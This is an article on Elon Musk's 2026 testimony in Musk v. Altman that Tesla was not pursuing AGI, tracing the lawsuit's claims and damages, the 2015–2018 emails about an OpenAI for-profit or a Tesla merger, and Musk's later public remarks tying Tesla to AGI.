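# Elon Musk's April 2026 testimony that Tesla is not pursuing artificial general intelligence

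## The lawsuit and why Tesla's plans came up in it

On 29 April 2026 Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, testified in federal court in Oakland, California, that Tesla was working on self-driving and was not pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. He was the first witness in a lawsuit he had brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

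Tesla's research came up because Musk was suing OpenAI, which competes with one of his own companies, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted the jury to consider that when weighing his testimony. Tesla was not a party to the case, which did not concern its cars or robots.

### The companies

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Musk gave it about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026), and left its board in February 2018. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in March 2019. *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* (Arab News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, as the trial opened, called that step critical for buying computing power and paying scientists when Google's DeepMind laboratory led the field. Microsoft became an investor in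 2019 and put in $10 billion in January 2023. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised again, becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. The nonprofit holds 26 percent of it. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion.

Tesla makes electric cars and sells driving software for them called Full Self-Driving (FSD). It is also developing a humanoid robot, Optimus. The company is publicly traded, and Musk testified that he owned around 15 percent of it.

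xAI is Musk's other AI business. He founded it in 2023, it makes the Grok models, and it has belonged to his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. It trails far behind OpenAI in usage, as Arab News noted, but Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* still called it a direct competitor.

### The claims

Musk filed *Musk v. Altman* in 2024. The defendants were Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Brockman, its president; OpenAI and many affiliated entities; and Microsoft. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers presided.

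Few of the 26 claims in Musk's original complaint reached the jury. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers let four go to trial against OpenAI (fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust) and one against Microsoft, for aiding and abetting the breach of trust, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Musk then dropped the fraud claims, and the judge agreed to this on 24 April, three days before jury selection, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026).

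That left two claims against OpenAI and its founders, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The first rests on the rule that money given to a charity for a stated purpose must be used for that purpose. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman took his donations on the promise of a nonprofit that would share its research openly, and then built a business on top of it. The second, related claim was that they kept gains they had no right to. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that it had spent Musk's money as intended.

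The law did not clearly favor either side. When Gonzalez Rogers refused an early request to halt OpenAI's conversion, she wrote that whether a charitable trust had ever existed was "a toss-up", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026).

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) called for nine jurors and allowed Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each to present their cases, and Microsoft eight. The jury's verdict was advisory. Gonzalez Rogers kept the final decision on liability, and she alone would decide remedies in a second phase. On 18 May, the jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

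### What Musk asked for, and the two damages figures

Three weeks before the trial, on 7 April, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, told the court that he would seek five orders if he won:

- an injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety and open research, with the court supervising future products, fundraising and deals that touched on them
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company
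- the surrender of the equity and other benefits that the two men had gained from the for-profit business
- the return to the charity of all other improper gains, including Microsoft's
- the unwinding of the for-profit conversion, which Musk called the most fundamental of the five

News reports put Musk's claim at either $134 billion or $150 billion. The first figure can be traced to an earlier notice, filed on 16 January, in which he asked for $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft. The two upper figures add up to $134.49 billion. Musk sought disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer hands over its gains whether or not the plaintiff lost a matching amount, so his claim could be several thousand times larger than his $38 million gift.

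Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, multiplied the current value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk, according to a summary in a court filing by OpenAI (2026). He put that portion at 50 to 75 percent. The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft* gave the valuation behind the claim as $500 billion. A 26 percent stake at that valuation is worth $130 billion, and half of that is $65 billion, almost exactly the bottom of Musk's range for OpenAI. Three quarters is $97.5 billion, well short of the $109.43 billion at the top of the range, so Wazzan presumably used larger inputs there.

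The $150 billion figure is harder to trace. It appeared in April after Musk amended his notice, but he named no sum in the amendment, and OpenAI complained to the judge about the omission. The Decoder's *Musk updates OpenAI lawsuit to redirect potential $150B in damages*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, put the potential damages at more than $150 billion. Arab News and Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) then gave the figure as $150 billion.

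The most likely explanation is OpenAI's rising valuation, since The Decoder predicted in January that the claim would grow with it, but the arithmetic doesn't really fit. If the claim had scaled with OpenAI's valuation from $500 billion to $852 billion, its upper end would have been about $229 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* still used $134 billion at closing arguments. That number is better documented because it is the top of a range Musk put before the court.

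Musk also changed who should receive the money. According to OpenAI, the January notice would have required the nonprofit to pay Musk personally. In April he said he wanted nothing for himself and that everything should go to the OpenAI charity. OpenAI called this an ambush and argued that he had no standing to recover money on the nonprofit's behalf, because Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed his claims of that kind in May 2025.

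### Why a carmaker's research mattered

OpenAI argued that Musk sued out of rivalry. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors in his opening statement that Musk had wanted "the keys to the kingdom", failed to get them, and only then sued. By closing arguments, the defendants said outright that his real motive was to gain an advantage for xAI. They could also point to his unsolicited $97.4 billion bid in February 2025 for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, which OpenAI turned down.

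Musk's lawyers asked Gonzalez Rogers to keep evidence about xAI's business and competitive practices, the 2025 bid and Grok from the jury. At a hearing on 13 March, she observed that Musk was asking for billions of dollars that he could then use to compete with OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says* (2026). She ruled in writing on 25 March, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She wrote that Musk's involvement in xAI was "highly relevant", particularly the extent to which xAI and OpenAI compete, and that his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue". But she barred the lawyers from turning the case into a side trial about xAI and the details of its corporate charter.

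It would have been hard for her to rule otherwise. xAI was a plaintiff, and the lawyers who signed the April notice signed for xAI as well as for Musk. Wazzan had also used Musk's equity stake in xAI as one of four grounds for his 50 to 75 percent estimate, and Musk could hardly base his damages partly on xAI and expect the jury to hear nothing about it. The other three grounds were Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding, the stake the founders tentatively planned for him in 2017, and his contributions other than money.

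Musk's April promise to take no money for himself weakened the judge's specific worry that he would spend an award on competing. It did much less to weaken the broader argument, because an order removing OpenAI's two leaders and dissolving its corporate structure just as it prepared to sell shares to the public would have helped any competitor, whoever received the damages.

Each Musk company that pursued AGI for profit also made it easier for the defence to argue that he was objecting to conduct he practised himself. Musk testified that the people building AGI should be free of any need to produce financial returns, but Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reported that he later acknowledged xAI is a for-profit company. He avoided elaborating because SpaceX was preparing a share sale and was in a quiet period, when securities rules restrict what executives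 can say about their company. One of Musk's own experts, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had permission to testify that companies have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the dangers.

The March ruling concerned xAI, but the same reasoning covers Tesla, which had been a possible rival to OpenAI for longer. When Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was also developing AI (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). Brockman testified that Musk told OpenAI's staff on his way out that he was going to work on AGI at Tesla (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). If Tesla was still doing that in 2026, and not working only on self-driving, Musk had two companies competing with the one he was suing instead of one. Denying it therefore helped him on this point.

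It is debatable how much any of this should have counted. A competitor can bring a valid claim, and a selfish motive does not show that OpenAI kept its promises. But the case depended heavily on what a few people had said to each other between 2015 and 2018. Musk was one of the main witnesses to those conversations, so his reliability mattered more than it would have in a dispute over a signed contract. OpenAI also raised a defence of "unclean hands", the doctrine that someone who has behaved badly in a matter cannot ask a court for fairness in it, based on Musk's efforts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. The jurors never reached that defence because they decided the case on the deadline.

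### What counts as AGI

AGI has no agreed test, and definitions used during the trial differed. AIChief's *On the stand, Elon Musk can't escape his own tweets* defines it as systems that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Futurism (2026) described it more vaguely, as roughly the point at which AI matches people. Microsoft and OpenAI needed a firmer definition for their 2019 contract, a 36-page document that became public as a trial exhibit. Lopatto and Field reported that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work."

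A machine can meet AIChief's definition and not the contract's, or the reverse. A system exactly as good as a typical person at every mental task would meet AIChief's definition but not the contract's, which requires it to do better than people. One that beats people at most paid jobs but is very bad at a few things nobody pays for could meet only the contract's. The contract also requires a high degree of autonomy, so a brilliant assistant that needs a human to direct every step would not qualify.

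For Tesla, the important difference between the definitions is that one refers to "intellectual" tasks and the other to "economically valuable work", much of which is physical. Software that only drives cars is not AGI under either definition because it does one job. A robot that could take over most manual labour would go a long way towards meeting the contract's standard, but it would have little to do with the popular picture of a machine that can reason about anything. Someone could therefore sincerely describe the same robot programme as AGI research or as something else.

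AGI was also important to the lawsuit itself. In his April notice, Musk described OpenAI, the charity he accused the defendants of betraying, as a nonprofit founded for the safe development of AGI.

### How the questioning worked

In an American trial, the lawyer for the side that called a witness questions them first, in direct examination. For Musk, that was his own lawyer, Steven Molo. The other side's lawyer then cross-examines the witness and may ask leading questions, which are worded to suggest the answer. In redirect examination, the first lawyer questions the witness again to clarify or repair what came out under cross-examination.

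Musk made the statement about Tesla during cross-examination, so OpenAI chose the subject. Ortutay reported that Musk told Savitt that day, "Your questions are not simple," and complained that they were designed to trick him.

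## Musk's plans for a for-profit OpenAI and a merger with Tesla, 2015 to 2018

Many of Savitt's questions were about emails Musk wrote while he was on OpenAI's board. Between 2015 and 2018, Musk helped found OpenAI as a charity, negotiated for control of a for-profit version of it, and tried to bring it into Tesla when those talks failed.

Most of this history is documented in writing. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises the trial exhibits one by one, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces many of the messages in full. OpenAI has published other messages on its website, but as the defendant it had good reason to choose ones that embarrass Musk. What people said in meetings is less certain because most accounts come from Brockman, Altman or OpenAI.

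### Early doubts about the nonprofit

On 20 November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Altman sent Musk a plan for a nonprofit linked to Y Combinator, the startup investment firm that Altman then ran. Staff would get a salary from the nonprofit along with Y Combinator stock. Musk replied that this muddied their incentives and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

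*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) presents this as Musk questioning the nonprofit from the start, but a couple of sentences are weak evidence for that. In another email that month he proposed an independent "501c3", the American tax category for charities, with any surplus going into its cash reserves. He also drafted much of the launch announcement, which described a nonprofit with no obligation to generate financial returns. The articles of incorporation of 8 December 2015 ruled out private gain for any person. Musk had settled on a charity by December, whatever he thought of an ordinary company in November.

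In the email about the 501c3, Musk offered the new laboratory huge amounts of Tesla's sensor data, but he kept the two organisations formally apart. When he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early supercomputer in April 2016, he stressed that OpenAI was "unaffiliated with Tesla".

In December 2016, Musk wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because it lowered the sense of urgency. In court he called this speculation, and it does read that way. But he wrote it about seven months before the for-profit talks began, so he didn't get the idea from his co-founders.

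### The push for a for-profit in summer 2017

The talks began because of the cost of computing. On 12 July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, told Musk and Brockman that the laboratory had to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might ultimately be enough for AGI. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, a rate at which $10 billion would have taken 500 years.

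The next evening Brockman texted Shivon Zilis about a meeting with Musk. Zilis advised OpenAI, worked for Musk and carried messages between the two sides. She later sat on OpenAI's board, and she and Musk have four children. According to the text, Musk had said that a nonprofit was definitely right early on but might not be right now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. This is Brockman's summary, but he wrote it the same day to someone who worked for Musk, so he had little reason to invent it.

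On 21 July, Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and wrote that it was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman answered that in 2018 OpenAI should become a for-profit company for AI research and hardware. On 11 August, an OpenAI program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and that night Musk called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

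Altman's position is less clear. He took part in the talks, but in September he wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Zilis reported that he was happy the for-profit plan had been dropped.

### The end of Musk's donations, and the August meeting

Musk stopped his regular donations just as the talks became serious. He made his last quarterly gift of $5 million in May 2017, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. He kept paying rent for OpenAI's offices until 2020.

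In November 2015, Musk told Brockman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. He gave about $38 million in total, less than 4 percent of that amount. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that other donors gave the nonprofit more than $90 million.

Musk's staff knew about the freeze before OpenAI did. On 20 August Zilis wrote that OpenAI would probably realise that week that its third-quarter money was on hold, and that she was unsure how this would affect the negotiations (Lopatto, 2026, *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*). Later that month Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, asked whether to keep holding the payment back, and Musk said yes. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever about the freeze on 1 September, so for at least twelve days he was negotiating with people who didn't know he had cut off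 their money. He testified that he stopped the payments because he was losing faith in OpenAI's direction. That may be true, but Zilis's note shows that his side was also considering how the freeze might affect the talks. According to OpenAI, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and running costs.

The worst argument of the summer took place in late August. *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* places it at Musk's estate south of San Francisco, and TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* recounts it from Brockman's testimony. Musk had just given his co-founders Tesla Model 3 cars, which Brockman took as an attempt to butter them up, and Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla to give him in return. When the others refused Musk the control he wanted, he thought for several minutes and then said, "I decline." He stormed around the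 table, and Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. Instead, Musk grabbed the painting and, on his way out, asked when the others would be leaving OpenAI.

According to LBC's report of the same testimony, Musk grew angry over a proposed division of the shares and said as he left that he would withhold new funding until they had sorted things out. If that account is accurate, he was already withholding the funding when he said this.

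This account of the meeting relies on Brockman's memory nearly nine years later, when he was a defendant. Musk did offer the cars in a July email, as thanks for the team's work, so the gift may have been less calculated than Brockman thought. The negotiations also continued after the meeting, and about two weeks later Musk wrote to Sutskever that he had "a really good feeling about this".

### The shares and board seats Musk wanted

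On 4 September Brockman and Zilis exchanged messages about Musk's terms. One of them wrote that Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50 and 60 percent of the shares. The message is a second-hand report of what Musk wanted. OpenAI attributes it to Zilis, and *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. OpenAI is probably right, because the same person mentions "your overrule provision", and the co-founders had asked for one.

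The precise figure comes from a table of proposed shareholdings that Birchall sent Musk that month. Musk would have held 51.20 percent, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each. The remaining 15.77 percent included a reserve for employees. Birchall described the table as a tidier version of one that Sutskever and Brockman were proposing, so the 51 percent was an offer from the co-founders, although they made it knowing what Musk expected. It falls just inside the range of 50 to 75 percent that Musk's damages expert later credited to him. Musk objected to one proposed table, telling the co-founders that they were "pushing too hard".

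The plan was for the board to hold the power, so board seats mattered more than shares. In the version Zilis and Brockman discussed on 4 September, Musk would always have three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was more. Sutskever then suggested three seats for Musk and one for each of the other founders. Musk replied on 13 September that he should have the right to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". His target was a board of 12, or probably 16 if the board ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

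| Board | Musk's seats | Co-founders' seats | Other seats | Musk's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 members (Sutskever's suggestion) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 members (Musk's reply) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% |
| 12 members (Musk's target) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| 16 members (Musk's larger board) | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

The fourth seat gave Musk a majority instead of a tie. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes the arrangement as four seats out of 12, which is correct for the board's target size but makes his starting position look much weaker than it was.

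Adding one director to the proposed board of seven would have ended Musk's majority, leaving him with four votes out of eight. But Musk also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. That meant six votes out of seven, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked any candidate. The co-founders could have blocked candidates too, but that would only have preserved his majority. Musk may well have meant what he wrote about giving up control, but under his proposed rules it could happen only with his consent.

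His shareholding would have been easier to dilute. At 51.20 percent, it would have fallen below half once new investors held about 2.3 percent of the enlarged company. He told the jury that his majority stake would have diluted quickly, which is plausible for the shares, provided he didn't buy most of the new ones himself.

Musk also took steps to create a for-profit. In September he texted Zilis and others that they should get going on "the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya". By a B corp he meant a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI adopted in 2025. A company named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. was on the register by 15 September. OpenAI says Birchall set it up on Musk's instructions, and the text message supports this.

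OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a call that month in which Musk wanted OpenAI to change from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" structured as a B corp or C corp. He said the nonprofit should still exist in some form. His lawyers had quoted the philanthropic part in a court filing and left out the corporate part. The full notes support some of what each side later argued, because Musk wanted a for-profit company with a charitable purpose.

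### Why his co-founders refused

The co-founders were already worried about control in August. Just after midnight on 28 August, Zilis sent Musk notes of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. The two men would accept Musk having a lot of control if he gave the company a lot of his time, but they wanted a guarantee that power would be spread out after the first two or three years. Their one fixed demand was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

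On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a long email on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that they had nearly accepted Musk's terms but now thought this would have been a mistake, because the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want that control, but the negotiation had convinced them otherwise. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while telling them that he hated the job. Musk had answered that they could always leave. This didn't reassure them, because once a company was close to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual who left.

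They had a smaller objection about Tesla. OpenAI was considering buying Cerebras, an AI chip startup, and Sutskever suspected that Musk would make the purchase through Tesla. He wrote that Tesla's duty to maximise returns for its shareholders didn't fit OpenAI's mission.

In the email, Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they couldn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

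Musk replied within nine minutes that they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would give no more money until they had committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. In a second message, he withdrew the for-profit terms.

Two of the most quoted stories about these talks are from memory and don't appear in the September email. OpenAI says Musk told his co-founders that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Altman testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said maybe he should pass it on to his children (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Altman's broader complaint was that Musk promised to hold control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so. The board proposal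 of 13 September is consistent with Altman's account.

Musk next wanted to tie the co-founders to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI, he asked for two more board seats and for the co-founders to promise not to quit for a set period or recruit colleagues if they did leave. Brockman and Sutskever never agreed, as Local News Matters (2026) also reported from documents OpenAI's lawyers showed Zilis in court. Lopatto reports that Zilis's notes included a more elaborate idea, that she, Birchall and another Musk aide, Sam Teller, would join the nonprofit's board to give Musk control of it. Zilis told Teller that she hadn't shared the idea with OpenAI.

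### Andrej Karpathy and the first plans for Tesla

In June 2017, while still on OpenAI's board, Musk hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's best researchers, to run Tesla's computer-vision work, Tesla Vision. He ranked Karpathy second in the world in computer vision, after Sutskever, and wrote in an email that OpenAI's people would "want to kill me but it had to be done". Musk testified that Karpathy had already decided to leave. The email doesn't rule that out, but its wording is odd if Karpathy was leaving anyway.

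OpenAI traces Tesla's hiring of Karpathy to early 2017, when Musk asked OpenAI to send people to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. OpenAI says Karpathy, Brockman, Sutskever and a colleague, Scott Gray, spent significant time on it, and that this led to the job offer. OpenAI published that account during the lawsuit, and the emails made public so far don't establish whether it is accurate.

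According to OpenAI, a few weeks after the for-profit talks collapsed, Musk told the others that the failure was fortunate because the new company could never have raised enough money. OpenAI says he began urging them to merge with Tesla instead, where they would have a $1 billion budget right away. Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017 give this account some support. They record that Altman was willing for Musk to pursue his own effort inside Tesla, and that Sutskever didn't want Tesla to be their only strategy. Musk also acknowledged in a deposition that he had discussed a merger.

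The same notes are awkward for OpenAI. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" and that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. In the end they left Musk on the board, but they clearly still wanted a for-profit company after he had told them to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

Lopatto reports from the exhibits that in November 2017 Musk was considering a "world-class AI lab" at Tesla. Zilis sent him a list of possible solutions, three of which involved developing AGI at Tesla: making OpenAI a public benefit subsidiary of Tesla, recruiting Altman as the "anchor" for what she called TeslaAI, or finding a way to hire Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Lopatto writes that Musk offered Altman a seat on Tesla's board, but Zilis testified only that this was "on the table" at one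 time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026).

### "Tesla is the only path"

The clearest evidence is an email exchange that began on 31 January 2018. Karpathy had sent Musk figures showing that Google was submitting far more papers to a leading AI conference than any other institution. Musk forwarded them to his co-founders and told them OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The only ways forward he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla AI, or perhaps both at once. He also ruled out raising money by issuing a cryptocurrency, which OpenAI had been considering. Brockman argued for expanding OpenAI and thought it should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

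Musk also asked Karpathy what he thought. Karpathy replied that night that computing power would be necessary, and possibly sufficient, to reach AGI, and that OpenAI couldn't pay for enough of it. He estimated that DeepMind might be spending half a billion dollars a year. He said that if OpenAI kept publishing research without the money to compete, Google could copy it and use it at a larger scale. He thought turning OpenAI into a company might bring in investment, but building a product would distract it from research.

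His preferred solution was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". He compared the plan to a rocket whose first stage Tesla had already built, with the Model 3's supply chain, onboard computer and internet connection. The second stage would be a full self-driving system, which OpenAI's researchers would help finish in two or three years. Tesla could then sell a lot of cars and trucks and use the revenue to pay for AI research on Google's scale.

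At 3:52 the next morning, Musk forwarded Karpathy's message to Brockman and Sutskever and wrote that "Andrej is exactly right". He said Tesla was the only path with any hope of competing with Google, and that even then the chance of success was small. The proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla in this form was Karpathy's, although he worked for Musk, and Musk adopted it within hours.

OpenAI's team didn't want to work at Tesla, and Musk left. He spoke to the staff on 20 February 2018, the date Zilis suggested his resignation from the board should take effect. He still hadn't sent the formal email on 25 March, when she reminded him.

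### Zilis's messages and the email to Gabe Newell

Around the time Musk left, Zilis asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing or begin to pull away. According to California Insider, he chose close and friendly, but said his side would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. He expected more to join over time without active recruiting. Lopatto reports that after hiring Karpathy, Musk asked for a list of OpenAI's top people to poach. When his lawyer asked at trial whether he had seriously recruited anyone besides Karpathy, Musk said he didn't think so, although he had told Zilis that his side would try.

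In her update of 25 March, Zilis told Musk that Altman was working on a way for large companies to invest in OpenAI with returns capped at 50 times their money, an early version of the capped-profit structure OpenAI adopted in 2019. In April she reported that Altman wanted to close a first round within four to six weeks. Musk considered investing and declined, but said he was "supportive in spirit", according to Local News Matters.

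In the March update, Zilis also wrote under the heading "TeslaAI" that Karpathy had three candidates in the pipeline and was drafting language for a possible public announcement. The announcement would present Tesla as a "full-stack AI lab", an approach she and Musk had already discussed. She warned him that the messaging was tricky.

Lopatto and Robertson reported that Musk emailed Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve, to say he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as an effective counterweight to DeepMind and had decided to attempt this through Tesla. Later that year, on 26 December 2018, he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant beside Google at zero unless it changed dramatically, and told his former co-founders that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

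### Whether he planned an AGI laboratory inside Tesla

Musk planned for Tesla to pursue AGI, at least from late 2017 until spring 2018. The best evidence is what he wrote at the time, because accounts of his farewell speech depend on memory and OpenAI's versions differ. In a December 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that he said he was leaving to pursue "advanced AI research at Tesla", but in January 2026 it wrote that he said he was going to focus on building AGI there. Brockman's testimony matches the January 2026 version.

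In the quoted emails, "Tesla AI" appears to mean more than the self-driving work Karpathy had joined Tesla to do, although Musk himself never uses the words "AGI at Tesla". The plan in Karpathy's email, which Musk called exactly right, was to use money from self-driving to fund a larger research effort in a race to AGI. The email to Newell also refers to a counterweight to DeepMind, which nobody needed in order to sell cars.

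It is much less clear how far Musk got in building a competitor to DeepMind. The documents from early 2018 show a very small start: a few job candidates, some OpenAI researchers he hoped to hire and an unfinished announcement.

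## What Musk told the public about Tesla and AGI, 2018 to March 2026

Musk was slower to connect Tesla with AGI in public than in his emails of early 2018. After leaving OpenAI's board, he began telling Tesla's investors that the company would be a major player in AI, but the product he promised them was self-driving. In 2019 he forecast a million robotaxis, or driverless taxis, by 2020. In 2021 he said Tesla's software would become more reliable than a human driver that year. Electrek's *Musk’s AI empire is unraveling* (2026) lists a similar promise for every year from 2019 to 2024, none of which Tesla met on time. Electrek covers electric vehicles, and its editor, Fred Lambert, is a harsh critic of Musk, but the dates are easy to check.

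Musk usually called this work "real-world AI". He described Tesla's cars as robots on wheels and boasted that the company had the best AI team on the planet.

### The first mentions of AGI, 2022

On 19 January 2022 Musk tweeted that Tesla AI "might play a role in AGI" because it "trains against the outside world", especially with Optimus coming. The Next Web reproduced the tweet in full, and Electrek reported it as a step beyond his earlier claims for Tesla. A chatbot learns mostly from text, while driving software learns from video of streets, which shows many things that nobody has written down. Some researchers think a machine needs that kind of experience to become generally intelligent. Musk said only that Tesla's work might contribute to AGI, not that the company was trying to build it.

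People were already asking whether such talk was meant for investors. In June, a commentary in Fortune (2022) suggested that misinformation about AI's progress might serve Tesla. Its writers had challenged Musk to bet $500,000 on his AGI forecast, and a large AI conference had offered to host a debate, but Musk hadn't replied.

Musk went a little further that autumn at AI Day, a three-hour presentation by Tesla's engineers. He suggested that Dojo, the supercomputer Tesla was developing to train its driving software, might ultimately make AGI possible, according to Pressman (2022), in *Elon Musk Buried The Lede On Tesla AI Day*. He also said a regulatory agency should oversee such technology. Pressman, an engineer who founded a company selling Tesla accessories, thought most viewers would have missed the AGI remark. He paraphrased it, so Musk's exact words are uncertain.

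Coverage of Tesla's May 2023 shareholder meeting has a similar problem. InsideEVs reported that Musk expected a huge impact from Tesla's progress in "real-world AI — or artificial general intelligence (AGI)". The reference to artificial general intelligence may well be the reporter's explanation, and a wrong one, since software can act in the physical world without being general. The report is weak evidence that Musk told shareholders Tesla was working on AGI.

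### How xAI changed the story

Until 2023, Tesla was the obvious investment for anyone who thought Musk would build AGI. That changed on 14 July 2023, when he presented xAI, a private company in which Tesla's shareholders had no stake, in a nearly two-hour audio talk on Twitter. According to Fortune (2023), he said its overarching goal was "to build a good AGI" with the purpose of understanding the universe. He wanted xAI to be an alternative to Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

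Musk said xAI would work with Tesla on AI software, that the relationship would be of "mutual benefit", and that it could speed up Tesla's self-driving work, according to Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk says xAI will use Twitter data and work with Tesla*, which drew on Reuters.

He made his two strongest claims about AGI and Tesla's existing technology within the next six months.

Musk made the first statement in August 2023, when he commented on an X post by an enthusiast for Tesla's driving software. "I think we may have figured out some aspects of AGI," he wrote, adding that the car had a mind, though not an enormous one. He was referring to software that Tesla was already running in customers' cars. Electrek quoted the post at the time. Later reports made the claim sound firmer by leaving out "I think" and "may have". Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong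 AI predictions* (2026) has Musk claiming that Tesla had figured out some aspects of AGI, and Ekpotu (2026), in *Elon Musk*, writes that he said the company had "cracked" them.

Musk was more direct on 29 December 2023, when he replied to a post about computer vision in self-driving cars. He wrote that all roads lead to AGI and that "Tesla is building an extremely compute-efficient mini AGI for FSD". CryptoSlate's *Musk claims Tesla developing efficient ‘mini AGI’ for self-driving car future* reported this as a claim that Tesla was developing AGI for its cars.

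"Mini AGI" is close to a contradiction for a system with only one job. "Compute-efficient" is easier to explain, because the software has to run on a small computer inside the car. Perhaps Musk meant that driving can't be solved as a narrow problem. A driver has to interpret a police officer's gestures or guess whether a child is about to run into the road. Software that handles every such case might need something like general understanding.

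If that is what he meant, building self-driving software was itself a way of pursuing AGI, whereas in court he treated the two as alternatives. The December 2023 post conflicts with his testimony more directly than some of his bolder predictions do, because he wrote it in the present tense. But the post was more than two years old by the trial, and Tesla's plans could have changed.

### Dividing the work between Tesla and xAI, 2024 and 2025

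In January 2024 Musk threatened to build AI products outside Tesla unless his control of the company rose to about 25 percent. He was already building some AI outside Tesla at xAI, which was several months old.

Engineers were also moving from Tesla to xAI. In April 2024 Ethan Knight became the fourth to do so, Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says he’s increasing salaries for Tesla engineers*. Musk wrote in response that Knight had been about to join OpenAI anyway and that "it was either xAI or them." He said that Tesla still had more than 200 excellent engineers working on AI and autonomy, and that he was raising their pay.

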